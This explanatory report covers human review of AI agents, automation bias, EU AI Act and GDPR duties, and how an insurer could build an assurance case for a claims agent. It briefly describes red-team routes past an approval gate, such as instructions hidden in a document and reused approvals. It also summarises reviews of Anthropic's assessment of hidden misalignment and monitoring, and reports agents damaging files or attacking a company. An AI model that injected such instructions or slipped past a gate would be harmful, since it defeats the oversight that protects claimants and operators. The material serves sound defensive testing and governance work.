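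Some users avoid permission requests altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that missing or inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of the reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed the command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but even an attentive person can't judge it without opening the script, which can contain anything.

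Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. A long record of approvals may therefore indicate tiredness or haste rather than trust. Tools that learn from past approvals what to permit may mistake a tired user's clicks for preferences.

People outside the software industry also approve actions they never asked for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 such people supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve or reject each action allowed 40 percent of these on average.

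Some of those approvals were sensible. Most people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which was outside the task but probably welcome. Approving access to private messages, as 12 of 34 people did, is harder to defend. Participants reported feeling in control regardless of how much they blocked, so a company can't judge whether its staff's review works by how in control they feel.

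### The moral crumple zone

When an approved action goes wrong, the approver is an obvious person to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people can wrongly attribute responsibility to someone who had little control over an automated system. That person is called a moral crumple zone because they take the blame and so protect the system, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. An Observer column, also titled *Moral crumple zones*, gives the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the safety driver in an Uber car as examples. A summary of Elish's work by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, adds that the blame can be misplaced by accident or on purpose.

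The insurer's claims handler could easily end up in this position. The gate formally gives the handler control, but the screen may show the agent's fluent summary and the second model's agreement first, with the plumber's report in an attachment. If the workload leaves no time to open the attachment, the handler has little real control. The log will still contain the approval, so the insurer can point to a complete and unaltered record and blame the person who had the least influence over how the system works.

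One way to judge whether the blame is fair is to compare the handler with other competent handlers working under the same conditions. If most would have noticed the burst joint, the blame is probably fair. If 86 percent would also have approved the refusal, the same share as in Anthropic's test, the mistake is weak evidence against this handler, and the people who set the workload and designed the screen bear more of the blame.

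### Whether better review works

These experiments may mostly have tested bad review. People might do better with fewer and riskier cases, the evidence in front of them and real authority to refuse. Some evidence supports this. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the agent's plans when asked to approve them, compared with 3 percent of individual commands. People can compare a plan with what they wanted, while a command may be hard to interpret. But they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the higher rate doesn't show that they are better at catching dangerous plans than dangerous commands.

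Because attention is limited, reviewers might catch more dangerous actions if they see fewer cases. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with each request, and concludes that sending the reviewer every action is less safe than sending only some. This result is calculated rather than observed in people, but Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate of the gain. A filter might send the reviewer only a few commands, including three-quarters of the dangerous ones. If the reviewer catches 17 percent of these, as testers did early in a session, the review stops about 13 percent of all dangerous commands. That is more than double the 5 percent stopped by a reviewer who receives every command and catches 5 percent of the dangerous ones, but about 87 percent still get through.

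Yan tested two ways of reducing the number of approval requests, and neither made people more careful. In one group, a model let eight of the 18 actions through and sent the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the task. Participants approved those seven 46 percent of the time, slightly more often than people who reviewed all 18 actions (40 percent).

In the other group, participants set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then approved 67 percent of the out-of-task actions that reached them. Selection partly explains this percentage, because people who chose "never" did not receive those requests. But the group also blocked fewer out-of-task actions overall, about 40 percent compared with 60 percent in the group that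 reviewed everything. With only 18 actions in about 11 minutes, the study could not show whether fewer requests would help someone who reviews them all day.

Evidence for showing people the facts first is mixed. In the experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, showing sources without an explanation reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 10 percentage points. They suggest placing sources above explanations but did not test this. Another option is to require reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the model's. Tsuchiya and Baba had all participants do this, and on the income task people still abandoned 79 percent of their correct answers when all three advisors were wrong. An insurer that adopts this approach may therefore not remove the pressure on its reviewers to conform.

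Making people think harder seems to work better. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites studies in which prompts to deliberate reduced overreliance, although users liked them less. It also cites evidence that people rely less on wrong advice when they have more to gain from checking it. An insurer could apply this by rewarding claims handlers for the errors they find instead of the files they close.

Other proposals remain largely untested. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that reviewers have the expertise to judge the output, rotate between tasks, and not benefit from approving it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists flagging irreversible actions as one alternative to approving every step. It also warns that attackers may tire reviewers out or give them harmless-looking summaries, so a design that works with honest inputs could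 still fail under attack.

A handler can't review an output without the authority to refuse it, but these experiments suggest that this authority isn't enough. Participants could reject any answer or action without a manager objecting or a queue building up, and they still accepted many that were wrong or dangerous. A handler with 90 files to close has the same tendency to accept them and is also under time pressure.

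## What laws, courts and frameworks require

Laws, standards and courts differ in what they require as proof that a system is explainable or that someone is accountable for it. Some rules require a design feature, such as automatic logging, while others require a document, a test result, an organisational process or an answer to the person affected. A separate checker can help an organisation comply with several of these rules, but it is not enough on its own to satisfy any of the main ones.

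### Which parts of the EU AI Act apply now

The EU AI Act of 2024 sets its most detailed duties for high-risk AI systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as credit scoring and recruitment. Annex I lists EU product laws, such as those on medical devices, and AI in the products they cover can also be high-risk. Some duties fall on the provider, which develops a system and supplies it under its own name, and others fall on the deployer, which uses it. A company that builds an agent for its own use can be both.

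The EU postponed the high-risk duties a few days before they were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. The postponement covers the articles on logging, information for deployers, human oversight and deployers' duties, so none of these applies as of December 2026. Chaturvedi and colleagues incorrectly state that the high-risk duties have applied since the original date.

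The regulation cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, noted in its *Human oversight guideline* (2025) that the European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight was still in development. Without that standard, providers have no agreed measure of how much logging or oversight is enough.

A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A bank could launch a credit-scoring agent in November 2027 and avoid the duties for as long as it made no significant changes to the design. LLM-based systems change often, so how long the exemption lasts may depend on whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change.

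The kitchen claim would fall outside these duties even in 2028, because Annex III's insurance entry covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health policies, not claims on home policies. If the same insurer used the same architecture to price health insurance, the system would normally be high-risk. An agent would read an applicant's file and propose a premium, a second model would review the proposal, and an underwriter would approve it.

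### Design features: logging and human oversight

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article specifies what the logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result.

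For the premium system, the provider would have to work out which events matter. A log that does not record when the underwriter gave approval might still comply. Ojewale and colleagues interpret Article 12 as requiring logs that let regulators verify whether a system met its legal obligations. The article itself requires only a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose" and does not mention checking compliance with the law.

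Article 12 requires logging, which separating the generator from the checker does not by itself provide. A single model with good logging could comply. Separation does help in practice, because each handover between components is an obvious point for the orchestration code to make a log entry.

Article 14 requires a design that lets "natural persons" oversee the system effectively while it is in use, so a second model can't fill this role. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the design must enable the people overseeing the system to understand its limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, override the system and stop it.

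The article requires effective oversight, which a screen with a summary, a reject button and a warning about automation bias may not provide, even if it might appear to meet every item on this list. In Anthropic's study, 86 percent of the testers approved a dangerous command that they could have rejected. The article does not specify what share of errors overseers must catch. A regulator would have to decide whether an underwriter who approves nearly everything is overseeing the system effectively, and would need data on wrong approvals to do so.

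*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The criticism is strongest for context, because the deployer decides how many files each underwriter must review in a day. The Act does not mention workload directly, but it does require deployers to give overseers the "necessary support", which a court could interpret as including enough time.

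The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring a separate check in its rules on remote biometric identification. Before a deployer acts on a match, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must verify it separately. EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The rule strictly separates the checkers from the system and from each other, but they must be people, so adding another model would not satisfy it.

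### Documents and test results

Article 13 requires providers to give deployers instructions for use. The instructions must state the system's purpose, the accuracy it achieved in testing and the metrics used, and any foreseeable circumstances that could lower that accuracy. They must also describe the measures for human oversight and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret the logs.

The article thus requires a document with measured results. Bandara and colleagues' five case studies would not be enough, because they include no accuracy rates. But a provider could comply without measuring the checker on its own. It could report that the premium system as a whole is 95 percent accurate without revealing whether the checker had ever corrected a mistake.

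The duty to explain is weaker, because providers need only describe "where applicable" the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. A system that can't explain individual outputs might therefore comply, as long as deployers can interpret the outputs and use them appropriately. The instructions also go to the deployer, so an applicant who is quoted a high premium may never see them.

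NIST, the US standards institute, has addressed the quality of explanations more directly. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in NIST's *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, set out these principles:

- **Explanation:** the system provides evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- **Meaningful:** the intended audience can understand the explanation.
- **Explanation accuracy:** the explanation correctly reflects the reason for the output or the way the system works.
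- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is sufficiently confident in its output.

A system can satisfy the first two principles by giving a false reason in plain language. The third rules this out because it essentially requires faithfulness. Phillips and colleagues distinguish this requirement from the accuracy of the decision. For example, the agent might set the correct premium for an applicant but attribute it to her age when her postcode determined it.

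A second model's agreement with the stated reason doesn't satisfy the third principle, so someone still has to test the explanation. A policy gate meets the principle by construction, but only for its own decisions. A checker may also help with knowledge limits by sending doubtful cases to a person, if it recognises them.

The principles are voluntary and set no passing score, so a company that cites them to support its explanations should be able to say which test it ran and how often the explanations were right.

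### Organisational processes

Article 26 of the EU AI Act governs how deployers use high-risk AI systems. They must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If they have reason to believe that a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. Deployers that use a system to make, or help make, decisions about people must tell those people.

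Nobody can satisfy these duties through architecture alone. A checker that flags unusual premiums could help the insurer notice a problem, but only if someone there reads the flags. A person would also have to decide to suspend the system and report the problem.

Article 26 also requires deployers to keep the logs under their control for an appropriate period of at least six months. Financial institutions keep them as part of the records that financial services law requires, which may mean longer. For other deployers, six months could easily be too short. If an applicant learns of a mistake a year after a company rejected her, the company may already have lawfully deleted the evidence. But keeping logs longer increases the risk to privacy, because they contain personal data. Chaturvedi and colleagues list this conflict between traceability and privacy among five tensions that no instrument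 in their review resolves.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a standard for the policies, roles and routines through which an organisation controls its use of AI, which together are called a management system. It applies to organisations of all kinds. Chaturvedi and colleagues describe it as covering several areas, including impact assessment, data, transparency and relations with suppliers. Independent bodies can certify that an organisation conforms to it.

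This certificate is evidence that the insurer has a process for managing AI risks, but not that its agent prices policies correctly or that its second model catches errors. The insurer could include the second model among its controls, but it could also be certified without one. Accredited certification began only in 2024 and 2025, and Chaturvedi and colleagues found little evidence about adoption.

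NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, divides an organisation's work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The organisation governs by assigning responsibility and setting policy, and maps by establishing how it will use the system and what could go wrong. It then measures and manages the risks it has found. Installing a separate checker would be one way to manage a risk, but an organisation that didn't test the checker's error rate would leave out part of the measurement.

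The framework is voluntary, but Chaturvedi and colleagues note that US federal procurement guidance, sector regulators and state laws refer to it. A companion document from 2024 covers twelve risks that generative AI creates or worsens, including "confabulation", NIST's term for confidently stated false content. The document suggests actions for each risk but provides no certification that a system has dealt with that risk.

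Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which the Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026, comes closest to the architectures that designers propose. It has four parts: limiting risks in advance, making people meaningfully accountable, using technical controls, and helping end users act responsibly. It recommends restricting the tools and data an agent can reach, and requiring human approval at significant points, such as before an irreversible action.

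A policy gate would implement much of this advice. But Singapore's framework also advises organisations to allocate responsibilities among the people and companies involved, and to audit whether human oversight remains effective. A gate can ensure that an underwriter approves every premium above a limit, but the insurer has to check for itself whether the underwriter still thinks before approving. Like NIST's framework, Singapore's is voluntary.

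### Answers to the person affected

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already entitles people throughout the EU to demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" when an organisation makes a significant decision about them solely by automated means. The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit information company, rated her credit standing too low. When she asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached this result, it said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that this was not enough for her to understand her score.

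The decision was final, but the company told her nothing more. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, found that the company had already done its duty. She sued again, and the court in Vienna appointed an expert. The expert concluded that she needed at least her data, the formula, the value the company had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert added that the company should also provide a list of scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

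The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR requires. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. The Court held that neither an algorithm nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people could not understand either. It suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result.

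An execution trace from an LLM-based system is therefore not an adequate answer, even if it is complete, because the person needs something short and intelligible. Separation helps the company find the relevant facts, but someone still has to turn them into an explanation.

The words "actually applied" are more demanding. A plausible reason written by the model does not satisfy them if something else produced the result. The expert's list would also be hard to apply to an LLM, which has no short formula with a fixed value for each factor. The Court's suggestion is more practical, since an insurer can follow it by rerunning the agent with one fact changed. The insurer should not ask the agent to guess what would have happened, because that answer could be as unfaithful as the original reason.

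Companies can't avoid the duty simply by calling their methods a trade secret. They must give the allegedly secret information to the supervisory authority or the court, which then weighs the competing interests. An insurer that wanted to protect its prompts might therefore have to show them to a judge. The ruling came more than five years after the Austrian decision in the woman's favour, so people may wait a long time for an explanation even when they have a clear right to one.

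This right would help the homeowner only if the insurer's refusal was solely automated. The insurer would probably argue that it was not, because a claims handler approved it. The homeowner could reply that the approval was a formality. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. The same may be true of an agent's proposal that handlers almost always accept.

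If the handlers review the proposals properly, this particular right no longer applies. Adding a competent human checker can therefore improve a decision while weakening the affected person's claim to an explanation.

Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills this gap. It covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of" the output of most Annex III systems, so it can apply even when a human makes the final choice. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

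The separated design helps the insurer explain the role of the system. The insurer could use the trace to tell the applicant that an agent proposed her premium, a second model agreed and an underwriter approved it. The main elements of the decision are harder to establish. If the underwriter simply accepted the proposal, those elements include whatever led the agent to propose that premium, which the trace may not contain.

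The Digital Omnibus did not postpone the chapter that contains Article 86, so read literally, the article has applied since 2 August 2026. It probably has little effect yet, because the rules that define high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027. The exemption for systems already on the market also covers the whole Act except its prohibitions. A court may have to decide whether Article 86 already applies.

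AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that Article 86 may have limited practical impact because it covers only high-risk systems and the GDPR contains an equivalent right. AlgoSoc is right about the limit to high-risk systems, as the kitchen claim illustrates. But it underrates the difference in scope between the two rights. Many companies will put a person at the end of the process, and the GDPR right may not apply there.

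*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations under Article 86 of the AI Act must let people challenge decisions effectively. The article doesn't state this, but the Court of Justice interpreted the GDPR that way, and it would make little sense for "meaningful" to require less in the AI Act.

### What the review behind LAAF found

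Chaturvedi and colleagues compare these instruments with the research literature. They searched five databases for work published between January 2022 and March 2026 and found 4,512 records. After removing duplicates and screening, they included 122 studies and separately analysed 12 regulatory and standards documents. They organise the results into four layers, which also form their proposed framework, LAAF. The last column of the table applies the layers to the kitchen claim.

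| Layer | Who answers for it | Typical evidence | In the kitchen claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and its origins | Model provider, and anyone who fine-tuned the model | Version, training-data record, test reports | Which model read the plumber's report |
| Application logic | Application developer and deploying organisation | Retrieved documents, guardrails, logs | The policy wording and the 5,000-euro rule |
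| Human oversight | Deploying organisation and the professional who reviews | Review records, power to override | The handler's approval |
| Governance and redress | Deploying organisation | Assigned roles, audits, incident and complaint records | Who set the workload and who handles the complaint |

The separation of generator and checker falls mostly in the second layer, and extends to the third if the checker is a person. It doesn't affect the model's origins or the homeowner's route to redress. The table also shows that the insurer can change its own rules and workloads but can't order the model's provider to change the model or disclose its training data. Chaturvedi and colleagues point out that the insurer can only choose another model, negotiate a better contract or rely on the provider's legal duties.

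The review identifies four gaps in the literature. Authors often call for human oversight without specifying what the person reviews, what information they have or what authority they hold. The field has no shared measures of accountability. Technical and governance researchers mostly work separately. Few studies test whether the proposed mechanisms work, for instance whether reviewers intercept harmful outputs or whether an incident leads to lasting change.

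Only 28 of the 122 studies were empirical case studies, and the review rated 28 studies as high quality overall. It found that technical mechanisms such as retrieval and logging were the most mature. The evidence for human oversight and governance was much weaker and often came from simulations, although the review describes the law as most specific in these areas. That description is debatable, because Article 14 lists what overseers must be able to do but does not set a level of performance.

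The lack of empirical work in the review is partly a result of how the researchers searched. They did not systematically search preprint servers, where much research on LLMs first appears. They also required each record to mention a field such as healthcare, finance or software engineering in its title, abstract or keywords. An experiment on whether two models make the same mistakes could easily have been missed for both reasons. Empirical work on oversight and redress in working organisations is probably scarce, but the review can't show how much experimental evidence exists about checkers.

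As Chaturvedi and colleagues state, LAAF is an untested synthesis. They compare it with fourteen other frameworks on seven criteria, and only LAAF meets them all. This is unsurprising because they derived the criteria from the gaps LAAF is supposed to fill and did the scoring themselves. None of the frameworks compared, including LAAF, has any reported validation in actual use.

The framework also assumes that a person reviews each output before anyone acts on it, but an agent may send an email or make a payment before any review. Chaturvedi and colleagues suggest that for agents, the third layer would need advance approval and limits on what the agent may do, while the fourth would need ways to interrupt the agent and reverse its actions. A policy gate can provide the advance approval, but it can't reverse actions already taken, such as sending a letter that the homeowner has since read.

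### Organisations before courts and regulators

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada, not its chatbot, responsible for false information the chatbot gave a customer. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family. It told him that he could apply for the reduction after travelling, but the airline's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to give him the reduction.

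Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. The tribunal ruled that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for all the information there. A correct statement of the policy elsewhere on the site did not excuse the airline, because a customer had no reason to trust one page over another. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay about 800 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

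A second model checking the chatbot's answers might have prevented the mistake or helped the airline defend itself, but the airline would still have had to answer Moffatt's claim. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, partly because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Showing how often the checker caught false statements about fares would have given the airline some evidence of care. Merely having a checker would have been much weaker evidence. The decision does not bind other courts, and it concerned a chatbot that only gave information.

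California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the break-in at Hugging Face, in a much larger case that may test what counts as adequate care for agents. The Los Angeles Times reported the state's allegation that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, November 2026). No court has yet ruled on this claim. Although agents carried out the attack, the company is the defendant, and its choice of safeguards is part of the dispute.

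Regulators also question organisations. Under the Digital Omnibus, the EU's AI Office is a forum in Bovens's sense. It can investigate and inspect the operators of AI systems it supervises, order changes and impose fines. It can add periodic penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily income or turnover until an operator cooperates. The operator can see the case file and defend itself, and the Court of Justice can cancel or change the fines.

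An operator can also be fined for giving the AI Office incorrect or misleading information. Chaturvedi and colleagues put the maximum fine at 7.5 million euros or 1 percent of worldwide turnover, with the lower of the two applying to small companies. A company therefore risks a fine if it forwards its agent's account of a decision without checking it, because the account may be false even if every component of the system has approved it.

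## How to assemble evidence for a particular system

An organisation that wants to show that its own system is explainable and accountable can set out its evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system has a property. When the property is safety, engineers call it a safety case. An assurance case has five parts:

- a top claim about the system
- sub-claims that together should establish the top claim
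- an argument for why the sub-claims are enough
- evidence for each sub-claim
- recorded reasons for doubt

*Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) calls reasons to doubt an argument "defeaters". It describes eliminative argumentation, a method in which assessors test an argument by trying to eliminate its defeaters. A defeater can concern the evidence, for example that the test cases were too easy, or the reasoning, since the top claim could be false even if every sub-claim is true.

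### A case for the insurer's agent

The top claim has to be specific enough that evidence could show it to be false. The insurer could claim, "When version 7 of the agent handles a water-damage claim and we refuse it, the homeowner learns the real reason, and someone here must answer for the refusal and correct it if it is wrong." The five premises from the kitchen case then become the sub-claims.

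| Sub-claim | Test | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The checker catches the agent's errors | Plant errors in the agent's proposals | It catches too few, or no more than a single model given the same computation |
| No refusal can bypass the gate | Try to send a refusal without approval | One attempt succeeds |
| The record is complete and unaltered | An outside auditor rebuilds sampled cases from the log alone | The auditor gets a case wrong, cannot decide whether a rule was followed, or misses an alteration |
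| The record states the real reasons | Change the facts behind a stated reason and rerun the agent | The decision stays the same, or depends on something the record omits |
| People can use the record, and someone must act on it | Handlers and claimants look for wrong refusals, and testers appeal | The explanation doesn't help them tell wrong refusals from right ones, or justified appeals change nothing |

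The insurer should decide what counts as "too few" before it runs the tests. Otherwise, any score the checker gets is likely to look good enough.

### Planting errors

Testers work in a copy of the system so no homeowner receives a wrong letter. They take 400 old files in which experienced adjusters agree on the right decision. In 200, they replace the agent's proposal with a wrong refusal, and the other 200 contain correct refusals.

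Suppose the checker flags 120 of the wrong refusals and 20 of the correct ones. Its catch rate is 60 percent (95 percent confidence interval about 53 to 67) and its false-alarm rate is 10 percent. If the agent proposes 10,000 refusals a year and 5 percent are wrong, the checker will flag 300 of the 500 wrong ones and 950 of the 9,500 right ones. About one in four flagged refusals will be wrong, and the checker will approve the other 200 wrong refusals.

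The insurer also needs to test whether the agent's own model can check proposals as well as the second model for the same money, a comparison that none of the published experiments on separate checkers made. If the second model costs five cents per claim, the agent's own model should get another five cents' worth of computation to recheck the same proposals. If it also catches 118 of the 200 errors with as few false alarms, the insurer has a working check but no evidence that using a separate model improves it.

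Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, so the insurer should also test the checker on natural errors. At an error rate of 5 percent, adjusters would have to review about 2,000 proposals to find 100 of them.

### Trying to get past the gate

Testers of the gate should have the source code and plenty of time. They might have the agent use a general email tool, reuse an old approval, offer 50 euros in full settlement, or make the rule engine time out. They could also hide instructions to the agent in a plumber's report. Because the sub-claim covers every refusal, one successful attack refutes it.

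A run of failures is harder to interpret. If the true rate of successful bypasses is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The Aegis firewall blocked 48 attacks, and for 48 trials the bound is about 6 percent.

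Even this bound holds only if the trials are representative of what the system will face. The 48 attacks were curated, so they don't support a bound of 6 percent, or any other figure, for attacks in general. The same problem affects much larger tests. *VeriWeave Govern* wrongly allowed none of its 60,000 synthetic cases. Setting n to 60,000 would give a bound of 0.005 percent, but n should include only the cases that the gate ought to have stopped. Any bound would also apply only to cases like those the researchers' program generates.

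Attackers don't choose their methods at random, so the insurer also has to inspect the system. It should list every account that can send a letter and confirm that only the gate can use those accounts. *VeriWeave Govern* also assumes that ordinary security measures protect the policy store, the source of identities, the cryptographic keys and the connections to evidence. Its benchmark does not test what happens if an attacker controls one of these. The insurer should record each of these assumptions as a doubt in its case, and remove the doubt only after checking the assumption.

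Once the system is live, someone should regularly compare the mail provider's list of letters with the gate's list of approvals. A refusal above 5,000 euros that appears only on the mail provider's list bypassed the gate in a way the testers didn't think of.

### Rebuilding cases from the log

To test the record, the testers need to know what happened. They can pick 60 incoming claims at random and keep their own record of each one, using their own software and watching the handlers. They then add ten staged claims with known complications, such as a blocked attempt followed by a retry, or an approval that came after the letter.

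An outside auditor receives only the log. For each claim, the auditor writes down what happened and in what order, whether the system followed each rule, and who took part.

The testers should count wrong answers separately from "undecidable" ones. An undecidable case usually points to a missing field, which the insurer can add. A confident wrong answer is worse because it could lead the insurer to blame the wrong person.

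If the auditor makes no mistakes on the 60 random claims, the upper bound on the error rate is about 5 percent. This bound is valid because the insurer drew the claims at random, but it applies only to similar claims and to auditors of similar skill. The staged claims don't count towards the sample size n. Finally, an employee with full access to the database should try to delete an approval. If the auditor doesn't notice, the sub-claim fails however well the auditor did on the other cases.

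Nian and colleagues propose publishing such results in an Auditability Card, a compact report modelled on model cards, which are developers' public summaries of their models.

### Changing the reasons

Suppose the agent's stated reason for refusing the kitchen claim is that old stains indicate gradual seepage. Testers delete the plumber's remark about the stains, edit them out of the photographs, and run the agent 20 times each on the original and edited files. If refusals fall from 18 with the stains to 4 without them, the stains mattered a great deal, but if refusals fall only to 17, the stains hardly mattered.

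The testers then restore the stains and remove the homeowner's two earlier claims. If refusals fall from 18 to 5, the earlier claims were decisive and the letter left them out. If both changes reduce refusals, the stains were only part of the reason.

The stated reason may be true even if the decision does not change, because the file might contain another sign of seepage, such as mould, that would justify a refusal by itself. The testers should therefore remove all the evidence of seepage before they conclude that the reason was false.

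With 60 randomly chosen refusals, three versions of each file and 20 runs per version, the test takes 3,600 runs. The runs should cost little compared with the staff time needed to edit 120 files convincingly.

The insurer does not need to run such an experiment on the gate. The *VeriWeave Govern* software issues certificates that list which changes would alter a decision, which it finds by applying the same fixed rules to the changed inputs. In the paper's example, the gate would deny an otherwise allowed action if that action sent secret data outside the organisation. These answers are exact, whereas the insurer can only estimate how often a change would alter what the agent does.

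### Explanations and appeals

The explanation has to help people tell wrong refusals from right ones. To test this, testers can give handlers a normal day's workload containing 100 wrong and 100 right refusals without the explanation, then repeat the test with the explanation and different files. Suppose handlers reject 20 of the wrong refusals without the explanation and 35 with it. If they reject 10 of the right ones both times, the explanation helps. If they reject 25 of the right ones with the explanation, up from 10, it has mostly made them more suspicious. Volunteers acting as claimants can take the same test by reading the letter and deciding whether to object, and on what grounds.

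The insurer then has to check that objecting achieves something. Testers can file appeals against staged refusals, some wrong and some right, without telling the complaints staff which claims are staged. If only 40 of every 100 wrongly refused homeowners appeal, and the staff reverse half of those refusals, only 20 of the 100 get their money. The sub-claim fails if the staff reverse justified appeals no more often than unjustified ones. It also fails if they pay the homeowners who complain but nobody corrects the fault that caused the refusals.

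### How the results combine

The top claim needs all five links to hold for the same refusal. If each link holds in 95 percent of cases and they fail independently, all five hold in about 77 percent (0.95⁵). For all five to hold in 95 percent of cases, each would have to hold in about 99 percent.

Failures at different stages may not be independent. The overall figure could range from 75 percent, if no refusal failed at more than one stage, to 95 percent, if the same refusals failed at every stage. Failures probably cluster, because on a busy day the checker may time out just when the handler is rushing. The insurer can measure the overall figure directly by following a random sample of refusals from the claim form to the end of any appeal and counting how many pass at every stage.

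### Testing again after a change

A new model, prompt or rule can invalidate any of these results. A new version of the agent's model may share more errors with the checker. A reworded prompt may stop the agent from writing down a reason it used to give, and a new permission may allow an action the old rules blocked.

Rules are the easiest to retest. *VeriWeave Govern* recommends running a fixed set of cases through the old and new rules, then inspecting every case that is newly allowed, reviewed or denied before the new rules take effect. The same comparison works for a model or prompt, but each case needs several runs because the outputs vary. The insurer should also add new cases each time, since developers tend to tune a system to the tests they know.

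It helps to write down in advance which changes the case covers. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that its assessment of two Claude models also applied to future models within a specified scope. The insurer might decide that its case still holds if it corrects the complaints address in the letter, but that it must repeat all five tests if it replaces the model.

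Some tests should also run on a schedule, because controls can fail without anyone noticing. A blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), reports that Anthropic disclosed a previously missed eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers. Anthropic then revised its earlier rating of the related chemical and biological risk upward.

### Who should run the tests

The people who built the system are poor testers of it. They tend to plant errors they have already thought of and guarded against, and they usually want to launch. A second team, like a second model, adds little if it sees only what the first chose to show it. An independent tester should choose the sample, have access to the system and be free to report a bad result.

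Outside testers of AI companies can't always publish all their evidence. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had extensive access and could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced similar work by METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, with protocols on conflicts of interest and cool-off periods. An insurer could ask its auditors to follow the same kind of protocols.

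### A real case and its reviewers

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains a large assurance case about whether the company's models might cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. It has eight main claims, several with sub-claims, and a section on limitations. The first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Others are that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely and that safeguards would probably prevent most of the harm.

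METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low as of July, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

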